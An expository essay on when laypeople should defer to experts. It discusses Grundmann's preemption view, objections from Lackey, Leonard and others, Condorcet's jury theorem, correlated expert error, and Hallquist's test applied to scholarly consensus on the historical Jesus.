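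Grundmann thinks higher-order evidence can undercut even a perfect proof. Suppose a mathematician has proved a theorem and then learns that she has been breathing a gas that makes invalid proofs seem valid. Her proof is still valid, but he thinks she would be irrational to keep relying on it. Grundmann names Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson among those who disagree.

### Grundmann's argument

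Grundmann argues that learning an expert's view undercuts a layperson's own assessment in much the same way. His argument concerns a claim, p, within the expert's field, and in a slightly shortened form it runs as follows:

1. The expert has very likely considered all the layperson's evidence about p that belongs to the field.
2. The expert has very likely judged that evidence rationally.
3. So a judgment that departs from the expert's is very likely irrational.
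4. If the layperson uses their own evidence as well as the expert's word, the result will either match the expert's judgment or depart from it.
5. If it matches, the layperson's evidence has made no difference.
6. If it departs, the layperson has good reason to think that they used the evidence irrationally.
7. It is irrational to use evidence in a way that one has good reason to think irrational.
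8. So the layperson cannot rationally use that evidence.

Grundmann gives the example of Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. When someone asks him to add 175,998 and 22,453, he answers 198,451 within seconds. A listener who then works out the sum in their head will either get the same answer, which Grundmann thinks changes nothing, or a different one, which is probably wrong.

The first step fails when the layperson has private evidence, and Grundmann excludes those cases. The third step assumes that the evidence supports only one rational answer. If two historians can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same charters, disagreeing with one of them is not a sign of irrationality. The assumption is reasonable for questions like the melting point of lead but doubtful for questions like why Rome fell. Grundmann admits that the seventh step is controversial and does not defend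 it at length.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks. If the listener also gets 198,451, Bryan is a little less likely to have made a slip. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, who points out that an expert's belief and a separate reason for the same claim can together support it better than the expert's belief alone. Grundmann could answer that any extra confidence would depart from the expert's own and so be irrational. But Bryan has considered only the two numbers, not the listener's sum. Similarly, experts can have seen all of a layperson's evidence without knowing what an independent person would conclude from it. That is why agreeing with the experts slightly raised the layperson's confidence in the earlier example.

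The comparison with the red light is also imperfect. Everything looks red in that light, so Fred's impression is worthless. But a layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time provides weak evidence, and learning what an expert thinks does not make that evidence worthless. Grundmann accepts that undercutting can be a matter of degree, though he has in mind cases where the evidence that someone is an expert is weak.

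*Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann 2026) develops the argument into a general theory of rational deference. It explains preemption as a form of higher-order defeat, answers the ten most common challenges to it, and argues that laypeople can defer in this way and still scrutinize experts.

### Four thousand pills an hour

Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. If the physician's word replaces the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for objecting. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority, because people are more certain that they should not take so many pills than that their doctor is a good guide to their health.

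Lackey thinks Zagzebski's answer concedes that the patient is weighing evidence, since the patient compares the doctor's advice with what they already believe and then decides whether to go on trusting the doctor. Grundmann also rejects the answer in *Preemptive Authority*. He argues that if the patient's medical reasons no longer carry any weight once the doctor has spoken, they cannot overturn what the doctor says, just as Fred cannot disprove the report about the red light by looking at the widgets.

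Grundmann's own solution is to limit preemption to *domain-specific* reasons, which depend on the evidence and methods of the expert's field. The patient may not rely on their own ideas about drugs but can still use other kinds of evidence:

- *What other experts think.* If doctors sometimes prescribed thousands of pills an hour, the patient would probably have heard of it.
- *Logic and the meanings of words.* A reader who is no physicist can reject a physics book that contradicts itself.
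- *Other fields.* Someone who knows no meteorology can use basic physics to dismiss a forecast that it will rain potatoes.

The restriction makes sense, because a medical degree is no reason to think that a doctor is better than other people at logic. But Grundmann concedes that even with this restriction, a patient in an isolated community with no news of other doctors could rationally believe that they should take the 4,000 pills. He adds that when a life is at stake, the patient may need a second opinion before believing any doctor.

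This is hard to accept, but the example is too extreme to be a good test. At 4,000 an hour, the patient would have to swallow more than one pill a second, day and night, and it takes no medical training to know that people need to sleep. A better test would be a doctor in the same isolated place who says fifty tablets a day and means five. The patient's only reason for doubt is that fifty seems a lot, which is a medical opinion. On the adviser view, the patient can have some doubt about the dose and ask the doctor to repeat it, whereas on Grundmann's view the patient should give that opinion no weight.

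It is also unclear where an expert's domain ends. Jäger discusses an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up at a clear sky and cannot see it. Constantin and Grundmann reply that the layperson's eyesight is as good a method as any the astronomer has, so the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority if the layperson did see the comet, even though the prediction was correct. Grundmann can partly meet this objection because he ties expertise to particular methods, so the astronomer is still an authority on calculating orbits but never was one on what other people can see.

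### True claims that seem absurd

Grundmann has a further reason for not letting patients and other laypeople reject whatever strikes them as absurd, which is that many true claims do. Imagine a rope tied tightly around the equator. Somebody adds 12 metres to it and lifts it so that the gap between rope and ground is the same all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero, because 12 metres is tiny compared with the 40,000 kilometres of the equator. Let *r* be the Earth's radius in metres and *h* the height of the gap. The rope was 2π*r* long, and now it is 2π(*r* + *h*), so:

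2π(*r* + *h*) = 2π*r* + 12

*h* = 12/(2π) ≈ 1.9 metres

Most adults could walk under it. The Earth's radius cancels out, so a rope around a tennis ball would also rise by 1.9 metres if someone made it 12 metres longer.

People do just as badly on the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, showing no car, and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Grundmann cites research in which an average of 85 per cent of people did not switch, although switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three.

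Mistakes of this kind can have worse effects than losing a car. The twin towers of the World Trade Center took 14 to 16 seconds to collapse in 2001, and an object dropped from the top would have taken about nine. Some people thought the towers could not have fallen that fast without explosives and turned to conspiracy theories. According to Grundmann, simulations have shown that experts should have expected roughly the time the collapse took.

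Lackey suggests that people could do better than always following an authority if they made an exception for highly doubtful claims. Grundmann disagrees, partly because of the psychologist David Dunning's work on how people judge their own competence. People feel sure of an answer when they can give reasons for it, when it comes to them easily, and when it fits what they already believe. Someone who knows little about a subject can have all three and still be wrong. Grundmann acknowledges that only evidence could settle which rule gives better results. His own examples cannot settle this, because he chose them for being surprising and true.

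How much a claim's apparent absurdity should count against it depends on who is making it. If one physician prescribes a ridiculous dose, there is good reason to suspect that the physician misspoke, mixed up two patients, was drunk or made some similar error. A whole profession is very unlikely to make that kind of error for decades. So a layperson who finds a claim absurd should first find out whether the experts really hold it. If they do, the feeling that it must be false is very weak evidence against it, because true claims can also seem absurd to laypeople.

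### The predatory expert

Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises the darker problem of experts who use their authority to abuse people. One of her examples, as Hexsel describes it in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects and such a doctor assures her that the procedure is standard, which is a medical claim. If his word replaces her own reasons on medical questions, she seems bound to believe him, and therefore to believe that he is not assaulting her. Lackey thinks any view with this consequence must be wrong, and she aims the objection at both the original and the restricted versions of preemption.

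Hexsel defends a restricted version in which preemption applies only to what an expert believes, and this doctor does not believe what he is saying. If he has already begun the assault when he reassures the patient, she has good reason to doubt his sincerity. If he reassures her beforehand, she can reason that he would say the same thing whether or not he meant to assault her, so his reassurance is no evidence that he doesn't mean to. She needs only logic and ordinary knowledge of how abusers behave to see this, and Hexsel concludes that she is then free to use her other evidence.

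The defence is right about sincerity, because whether someone is lying is not a medical question. But honest doctors also say that their procedures are standard, so any patient could reason that her doctor would say so anyway. If that were enough to free her from preemption, hardly any patient would have to defer. The defence also doesn't help a patient whose doctor sincerely believes that a harmful procedure is standard. The adviser view handles all these cases more simply, because it lets the patient count what the doctor is doing, and her sense that it is not part of any normal examination, as evidence against what he says.

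### The intern and the physician

Leonard objects to preemption with an ordinary medical case. Fiona goes to hospital with a sore foot and needs to know whether she has Condition A or Condition B. Irene, an intern, and Phyllis, an experienced physician, independently examine the same evidence. Irene tells Fiona that she has Condition A, and Phyllis then says the same. Leonard thinks Fiona clearly should be at least slightly more confident of the diagnosis than if she had seen only Phyllis. But on the preemption view, an expert's word replaces ordinary evidence, which includes Irene's word because she is not yet an expert. Fiona should therefore be exactly as confident as if Irene had never spoken.

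Some invented numbers support Leonard. Suppose the two conditions seem equally likely at first, Phyllis is right 90 per cent of the time, Irene is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Fiona's confidence in Phyllis's diagnosis should then be:

| What Fiona hears | Confidence in Phyllis's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Phyllis only | 90 per cent |
| Irene agrees with Phyllis | 97.3 per cent (0.72/0.74) |
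| Irene disagrees with Phyllis | 69.2 per cent (0.18/0.26) |

Leonard considers several ways of saving preemption, including counting interns as authorities too, so that Fiona has two authoritative reasons instead of one. He replies by changing the case so that Fiona is also an intern, has examined the evidence and thinks she has Condition A. Irene is now her equal and cannot be an authority for her, but the agreement of all three should still make Fiona more confident.

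Another way, which Leonard bases on Dormandy's work, is to let an authority's word replace only the evidence against it. This gives the right result when Irene agrees, but when she disagrees, it implies that Fiona should ignore her and be as confident as if she had heard only from Phyllis.

Finally, Fiona might stop treating Phyllis as an authority because of the disagreement. Leonard answers that an intern's dissent makes Phyllis only a little less likely to be right, so she is still an expert and far more reliable than Fiona. If the possibility of a mistake were enough to remove an expert's authority, no expert would have authority.

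The case is complicated because Phyllis hears Irene's diagnosis before giving her own. If Phyllis said how confident she was, that confidence might already reflect Irene's agreement, and Fiona should not count the agreement again. But doctors often give only a diagnosis, and then Irene's opinion gives Fiona additional evidence.

Grundmann could also reply that Irene's diagnosis is evidence about what other people think, which he lets laypeople use. He says that if a thousand laypeople did a sum independently and all got the same answer, their agreement could outweigh an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. But if Fiona is an intern too, this reply would let her use Irene's assessment of the test and not her own, which is just as good. It is hard to see why the same judgment should count only when it comes from a colleague.

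### How much difference it makes

With these restrictions, preemption no longer applies to private evidence, evidence from outside the expert's field, what other people think, or questions with more than one rational answer. Lackey complained that Zagzebski's exception for outrageous advice turned preemption into weighing, and each new exception makes the complaint more persuasive. Preemption still differs from the adviser view in giving no weight, rather than a little, to a layperson's own assessment of the evidence they share with the experts.

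For basic facts, weighing one's own reasons with expert judgment makes almost no difference. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, and that experts are right 99.9 per cent of the time and a layperson who looks at the evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On the preemption view, the layperson should be 99.9 per cent confident in the experts' answer whatever they make of the evidence. On the adviser view, they should be about 99.93 per cent confident if they agree with the experts and 99.85 per cent if they disagree. The difference is too small to affect any ordinary decision about the date of the Battle of Hastings or the melting point of lead.

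The views diverge further when experts are only moderately confident, or when the layperson knows nearly as much as they do, as an intern or a statistician reading a medical trial might. A judgment almost as reliable as the expert's is too useful to ignore. The adviser view is more plausible here, provided people are honest about how good their own judgment is.

The two views may also differ in how they leave people who lose faith in an authority. Lackey worries that someone who has relied entirely on one authority will have passed up many chances to gather evidence and think about it, and will be left with very little if the authority turns out to be a fraud. Grundmann replies that people can usually turn to other experts. A pupil who learned that his history teacher had invented his qualifications could still believe that the Norman Conquest began in 1066 without having read any chronicles,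 because other historians give the same date.

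## When agreement among experts is good evidence

A second expert's agreement is stronger evidence when the two experts are less likely to make the same mistake. For example, other historians can help the pupil check the date given by the fraudulent teacher only if they did not get it from that teacher.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can be more reliable than its members. Imagine people voting on a question with two possible answers. Condorcet assumed that each voter is more likely than not to be right, and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. On these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the results are:

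| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 per cent |
| 3 | 64.8 per cent |
| 11 | 75.3 per cent |
| 101 | about 98 per cent |

If three independent voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total probability of 0.648. When voters are usually wrong, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a group of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

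Unanimous agreement is better evidence than a bare majority. Suppose two answers seem equally likely, and three independent experts, each right 80 per cent of the time, all choose the same one. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time and all wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, so their shared answer has a 98.5 per cent chance of being right (0.512/0.520).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, both of Condorcet's conclusions are controversial, and later writers have tried to find better premises for them or to derive rival conclusions. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that no single interpretation of probability justifies both of the theorem's premises at once. Roughly, this is because experts are competent largely through shared evidence and methods, and anything they share can mislead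 them all.

If the evidence in some field is misleading on 2 per cent of questions, most of the experts will be wrong together on those questions. A majority can therefore never be more than about 98 per cent reliable, however many experts join it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem for more realistic conditions and concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups", which is a sensible view of experts too.

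### How much shared error costs

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a quantity, such as the age of a rock, and their errors are typically equally large. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the error in their average is:

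σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

For *m* independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would do as well as the *n* correlated ones:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If 100 experts' errors correlate at 0.1, they count as about nine independent ones. Another 900 would add less than one more, because at that correlation the total can never exceed ten (1/0.1). *In defence of epistemic modesty* uses the example of people guessing how many sweets are in a jar. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically about ten times closer to the truth than a single guess. With a correlation of 0.1, it is only about three times closer.

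The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and only loosely to yes-or-no questions. It is also hard to use, because measuring ρ requires a long list of questions that the experts have answered and whose true answers are now known. But it shows that we can learn little from the number of experts who agree without some idea of how they came to agree. The 40 studies that confirmed the count of 48 chromosomes shared so many faults that they may have provided little more evidence than one or two independent studies.

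### Followers and checkers

Correlation is greatest when one source merely repeats another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this in 2001 with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. As Boaz Miller explains in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Goldman held that a second person's agreement counts only to the extent that they are more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Followers who would agree in either case add no evidence, however many there are. Much the same is true of the writers who copied the story about spinach and the decimal point.

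Most experts do not follow a source blindly. Jennifer Lackey replied to Goldman in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who rely on a source often also monitor it. A chemist who accepts a colleague's result may know the colleague's record, notice whether the result fits other findings, and reject it if something looks wrong.

Even a fairly poor check adds some evidence. Suppose the colleague is right 90 per cent of the time, and the chemist would accept 95 per cent of the colleague's true claims and half of the false ones. If the chemist accepts one of the colleague's claims, the probability that it is true rises from 90 to 94.5 per cent (0.855/0.905). Goldman's test gives the same result, so he and Lackey disagree mainly about how common uncritical followers are.

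Miller objects to Goldman's test for a different reason. Groups that deliberate and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than isolated individuals, even though their members depend on one another. The 99 physicists in Hardwig's example relied on each other throughout and would have discovered nothing by working separately.

### What best explains a consensus

Another approach is to ask why the experts agree. The philosopher of history Aviezer Tucker thinks shared knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that is uncoerced, large and diverse. In the Soviet Union, biologists risked being sent to the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity, so their agreement on it was not evidence that it was true. Tucker applies his account to historians in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004).

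Tucker calls a group diverse when its members have no other trait in common, such as an ideology or a shared interest, that could explain why they agree. He compares this to a controlled experiment. If the people in a group have nothing in common except that they took a drug, the drug probably caused whatever happened to them all. The group also has to be large, since three very different people might agree by chance.

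The consensus on the date of the Battle of Hastings is good evidence because English and French historians accept it, as do Catholics, Protestants and Marxists, and nobody punishes those who dissent. A consensus among one country's historians that a neighbouring country started a war is much weaker evidence, because patriotism could explain their agreement.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon has argued that diversity gives less protection than Tucker supposes, since different biases can push people in the same direction. Miller illustrates this with stomach ulcers. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused them, and rejected the theory that bacteria did. Miller gives several unrelated reasons for this:

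- A prominent scientist had published an influential paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status.
- Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive in.
- Drug companies sold patients acid-reducing medicines for years, whereas a single course of antibiotics would cure an infection.

In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for their work. Another philosopher, Paul Thagard, explains the long delay differently. He thinks the bacterial theory did not fit well enough with other knowledge until the 1980s, in which case doctors had some reason to reject it. But Miller's argument only requires that such coincidences of bias are possible, and that seems right.

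Tucker can reply that he counts only complete agreement as a consensus, and that many conflicting biases would very probably leave some dissenters. Miller answers that complete agreement is always unlikely. If each of 100 people has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them do is only 0.6 per cent, though the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would be odd to conclude that there is no consensus about it.

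Miller therefore proposes three conditions of his own. Knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus when all of them hold:

- *Social calibration*: the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. At a United Nations conference on population in 1994, delegates agreed on a document containing phrases such as "reproductive rights", which they may have interpreted quite differently.
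- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: the consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing any that seems to conflict.
- *Social diversity*: the experts come from different backgrounds and have different interests.

He defends the need for diversity with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that population studies and chemical analyses of smoke both support this conclusion. Then it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The lines of evidence still seem to agree, but the companies' money may now explain the agreement better than knowledge does.

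These conditions are matters of degree, and a consensus that does not meet them may still be correct, but Miller claims that the agreement then gives outsiders no additional reason to believe it. The consensus that humans have 48 chromosomes, for example, failed the second condition because it rested on a single kind of evidence.

A layperson can find out who paid for a study more easily than whether several kinds of evidence fit together. But they can often learn from a textbook or an encyclopedia whether a claim rests on one method or many.

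### Why disagreement on other questions can help

Experts sometimes hide their disagreements to protect their authority. In 1956 a panel of geneticists reported to the United States National Academy of Sciences on the dangers of atomic radiation. The historian and philosopher John Beatty found that the geneticists had presented themselves as united even though they disagreed about a good deal, including how to calculate the results. They worried that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty, and that physicists would claim the subject for themselves if the disagreements showed.

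Finnur Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that hiding disagreements of this kind is a mistake. If experts openly disagree about some questions in their field, outsiders have more reason to trust them on the questions where they agree. He reasons that experts may reach a consensus because they judged the evidence critically and found it overwhelming, or because they followed their peers or some leading figure. The consensus alone does not show which explanation is right. But people who follow each other should agree about nearly everything, so disagreement on related questions is evidence that the experts judged critically.

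Disagreement on other questions raises the probability that a consensus is justified exactly when experts are more likely to disagree on those questions if the consensus is justified than if it is not. Dellsén thinks this is usually the case, because a group that accepts one claim on poor evidence probably accepts others too easily. Suppose that 80 per cent of the consensuses in some field are justified, and that experts disagree about neighbouring questions 90 per cent of the time when their consensus is justified and 50 per cent of the time when it is not. An outsider who learns that the experts disagree about neighbouring questions should then raise their confidence that the consensus is justified from 80 to about 88 per cent (0.72/0.82).

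Dellsén adds that experts who disagree about other questions probably use different assumptions or standards of evidence. If they still reach the same conclusion on one question, that conclusion does not depend on any single set of assumptions. For instance, historians who disagree about Harold's oath still agree on the year of the Battle of Hastings.

People often doubt a consensus because the experts disagree about other questions. Critics of climate science, for example, point to disputes among climatologists about short-term temperature trends. One could defend this reasoning by saying that rational people with the same evidence would agree, so disagreement is a sign of irrationality. Dellsén replies that the experts may have different evidence or background beliefs. Even if some of them are irrational, their disagreement does not suggest that all are. The experts who judge the evidence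 well also belong to the consensus, and they would probably not have joined it if the evidence were poor.

Experts' disagreement on some questions is a reason to trust their agreement on others only if the questions belong to the same field. Physicists' disagreements about God, for example, are no reason to trust their agreement about electrons. Even within a field, such disagreement is only one consideration. Geneticists in the 1940s disagreed about a question as important as whether genes were made of protein or DNA, but they still agreed on the wrong number of human chromosomes.

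### When experts defer to each other

Experts have the same reasons as laypeople to take their colleagues' opinions seriously, but if they all do so, those opinions become less useful to everyone else. *In defence of epistemic modesty* shows how this leads to double counting. Adam is 80 per cent confident that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, is 40 per cent confident. Beatrice sensibly moves to the average, 60 per cent, but Adam does not change his mind. Charlie now looks at the tree and is also 40 per cent confident. The average of the three original judgments is about 53 per cent:

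(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.53

But Charlie hears only Beatrice's revised figure, so he calculates:

(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6

He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. In a large field, this kind of counting could produce a consensus that few people would have reached on their own.

John Stuart Mill gave a more general argument for challenging accepted views in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people need dissenters to correct false opinions, and that even when an opinion is true, they need dissenters to know why it is true and to be justified in relying on it. He remarked that if nobody had been allowed to question Newton's physics, people could not be as sure of it as they were. Physicists did later find errors in it, which gives Mill some support. But his argument only requires that some competent people keep looking for mistakes, and a layperson who accepts a consensus does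 not stop them.

Experts can avoid double counting by reporting two opinions, one based only on the evidence they have judged themselves and one that also considers what others think. Beatrice would tell Charlie, "It looks 40 per cent likely to me, but I actually believe 60." The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces this idea to discussions among bloggers, including Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, who recommended it in 2009. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but pointed out that the line between the two kinds of opinion is blurred. Somebody who recently looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or vaguely remembers doing so years ago, is relying on other people.

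Reporting both opinions also lets experts work on unpopular ideas without overestimating the chance that those ideas are right. *In defence of epistemic modesty* quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should develop his own view of the economy as if the consensus did not exist, but that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour.

Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends a similar distinction between what experts believe, all things considered, and what they accept when speaking as experts. A doctor who gives a second opinion should base it on the symptoms and test results and ignore the first doctor's diagnosis, even if she believes that diagnosis is probably right. Experts who do this are no more reliable individually, but Dellsén argues that their agreement is better evidence for other people.

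Dellsén offers a proof that compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept a claim. The members of one group depend more on each other, so they agree more often. Dellsén also assumes that if the claim is true, both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously. It follows that agreement in the more independent group is stronger evidence that the claim is true.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about true claims. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two pairs of experts judge 1,000 claims, half of which are true. Each expert accepts 400 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones. One pair judges independently, and both members accept 340 of the same claims. The other pair's judgments are more dependent, and both members accept 400 of the same claims.

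| Pair | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 320 | 20 | 94 per cent |
| Dependent, on Dellsén's assumption | 320 | 80 | 80 per cent |
| Dependent, on the opposite assumption | 380 | 20 | 95 per cent |

Under Dellsén's assumption, all the additional agreements of the dependent pair are on false claims. If they were all on true claims, the dependent pair's agreement would be slightly better evidence. Dellsén told Wright that he meant to compare only groups that already agree, but the last column compares such groups and the problem remains.

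Wright still thinks experts should judge for themselves, but for a different reason. Experts differ in skills and knowledge, so each may notice mistakes the others would miss. If one takes a colleague's word instead, the group loses a chance to catch a mistake. This argument depends on the experts being different, because ten people with identical training, even if they think independently, are rather like one person checking the same evidence ten times. It also depends on how groups actually reason, which no proof can settle, but it is the more convincing of the two arguments.

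### Opinions that one could have predicted

Laypeople usually cannot measure how independent experts are. In *Trusting Expert Consensus* (2013), the writer Chris Hallquist suggests a simpler test, which is to discount the experts' opinion if one could have predicted it from facts unrelated to whether it is true. For example, a company's lawyers provide little evidence when they say the company did nothing wrong, because they would have said so anyway.

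Hallquist's main example is whether Jesus existed, or more exactly, whether Christianity goes back to the followers of a single Jewish preacher whom the Romans executed in Palestine in the first half of the first century. Nearly all biblical scholars think it does. But most of them are Christians or Jews, and many trained at seminaries. Someone who didn't know the evidence could have predicted that Christian scholars would believe Jesus existed.

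Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a Christian scholar has a 99 per cent chance of affirming that Jesus existed if Jesus did exist, and a 95 per cent chance if he did not. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that Jesus existed should be only 51 per cent confident after hearing this scholar affirm it. If a non-religious scholar's chances are 80 and 20 per cent, hearing that scholar affirm it should make the same person 80 per cent confident.

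Hallquist therefore looks at the non-religious scholars. Jacques Berlinerblau, an atheist in the field, once guessed that a typical meeting of a thousand biblical scholars would include a couple of dozen atheists. Richard Carrier, a historian who doubts that Jesus existed, listed six scholars, himself included, who either shared his doubts or thought agnosticism was reasonable. Subtracting Carrier's 6 from Berlinerblau's roughly 24 leaves 18, so Hallquist estimates that probably at least 75 per cent of non-religious experts are fairly confident that Jesus existed.

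This is a very rough figure, as Hallquist partly admits. The 24 is a guess about attendance at one meeting, whereas the six could come from anywhere, and it is unclear whether the 24 includes agnostics. Two of the six may have been religious. Thomas Brodie considered himself a Catholic, and Kurt Noll described himself as "theistic off the job". Without them the estimate would be 83 per cent. But Brodie had kept his doubts quiet for decades, and others may have too.

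Neil Godfrey, writing on the blog Vridar, thinks Hallquist's rule instead supports agnosticism about whether Jesus existed. He argues that almost all the non-religious scholars used to be believers, that people do not like to admit they were completely wrong, and that Jesus is an important figure in Western culture, even to atheists. Godfrey adds that scholars have mostly taken Jesus's existence for granted. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, who is agnostic about God, even described his own book on the question as the first serious attempt in his field to argue that Jesus existed.

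Godfrey's point about former believers is weak. These scholars had already given up the resurrection, the miracles and often God, so it would be strange if embarrassment kept them from denying that an ordinary preacher existed. Hallquist also notes that many liberal Christian and Jewish scholars have accepted that there was no historical Moses. He warns against inventing explanations afterwards for opinions one dislikes, because almost any opinion looks predictable once one knows what it is. Godfrey's other point is better, because scholars who have never examined a question add little evidence by agreeing on it.

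Carrier goes further and counts only experts who have studied the strongest case against a consensus, or at least enough of it to identify serious mistakes. He says this excludes nearly all historians of Jesus. He allows experts to ignore incompetent challenges, because otherwise a crank could invalidate a consensus by writing a long book. But someone has to decide which challenges are competent, and Carrier is not a neutral judge of his own.

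Richard Carrier published his full case in *On the Historicity of Jesus* (2014), in which he put the probability that Jesus existed at no more than about one in three. Specialists have since engaged with it, including Daniel Gullotta, who wrote a long, critical review in 2017, but few have changed their minds. Nearly all scholars of early Christianity and ancient history, religious or not, still think that Jesus existed.

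A layperson should probably accept the expert consensus about Jesus, but with less confidence than the consensus about the Battle of Hastings. The earliest surviving sources on Jesus are Paul's letters, written about twenty years after the crucifixion, and Christians wrote most of the others. Historians have a much wider variety of independent evidence for the battle.

### When the experts are divided

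How much agreement is enough also matters. Hallquist distinguishes three grades:

- *Overwhelming consensus*, with no more dissenters than the few per cent of people who will give an absurd answer to any survey. This should almost always outweigh whatever other evidence a layperson has.
- *A strong majority*, such as the 72.5 per cent of economists who agreed in 2000 that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare. This is good evidence, but other evidence can sometimes outweigh it.
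- *A bare majority or none*. This shows much less, and laypeople may often form their own opinions.

The economists agreed about tariffs more than the main figure suggests. Another 20.1 per cent agreed with provisos, and only 6 per cent generally disagreed.

Huemer advises suspending judgment when experts disagree, and *In defence of epistemic modesty* similarly recommends having little confidence in any answer. Suppose someone has read about economics for a few months and now favours one school of thought. An outsider who knew that professional economists were divided would hardly change their mind because this amateur had picked a side. The amateur has no better reason than the outsider to be swayed by his own opinion.

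Hallquist does not always suspend judgment when experts are divided. He thinks a non-physicist can reasonably favour the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for instance, although physicists have no majority view. He argues that the experts' opinions then carry little information, so other evidence should count for more. That is true, but questions that divide experts are usually hard, so a layperson's own judgment is likely to be even less reliable than usual. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time on such questions should be 52 per cent confident in their answer, which is barely different from suspending judgment.

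There are exceptions. A statistician may be able to see that one side in a medical dispute relies on a faulty analysis. People also have to act before a dispute is settled, as when two surgeons give a patient different advice. The patient can choose an operation without believing it is the better one.

Someone who suspends judgment on a disputed question can still accept related claims that experts agree on. Physicists who disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics use the same equations and predict the same experimental results, so Miller would limit the consensus to what all the interpretations share. Similarly, a layperson can be undecided about why the western Roman empire fell and still accept the dates.

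## Telling who the experts are and what they agree on

Laypeople can defer to a consensus only if they know whose opinions count towards it and what those people think. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Another doctor could ask about diseases and judge the answers, but a layperson doesn't know which answers are right. Judging an expert's reliability seems to require the expertise that the layperson lacks.

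Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. It is worst when two apparent experts contradict each other, because the layperson cannot believe both.

### Five sources of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, lists five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson choose between rival experts:

1. the arguments they give
2. whether other experts agree with them
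3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the degrees and licences they hold
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments are the least useful of these. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A layperson may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other never does, and Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. But he warns that a well-coached witness can also seem to have all the answers.

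Agreement from other experts is better evidence, provided they are not all repeating one source. Goldman would not advise believing creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than biologists do. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general.

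Credentials are easy to look up, but they are only as good as the institution that awarded them. Conflicts of interest are often easy to discover too, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to see.

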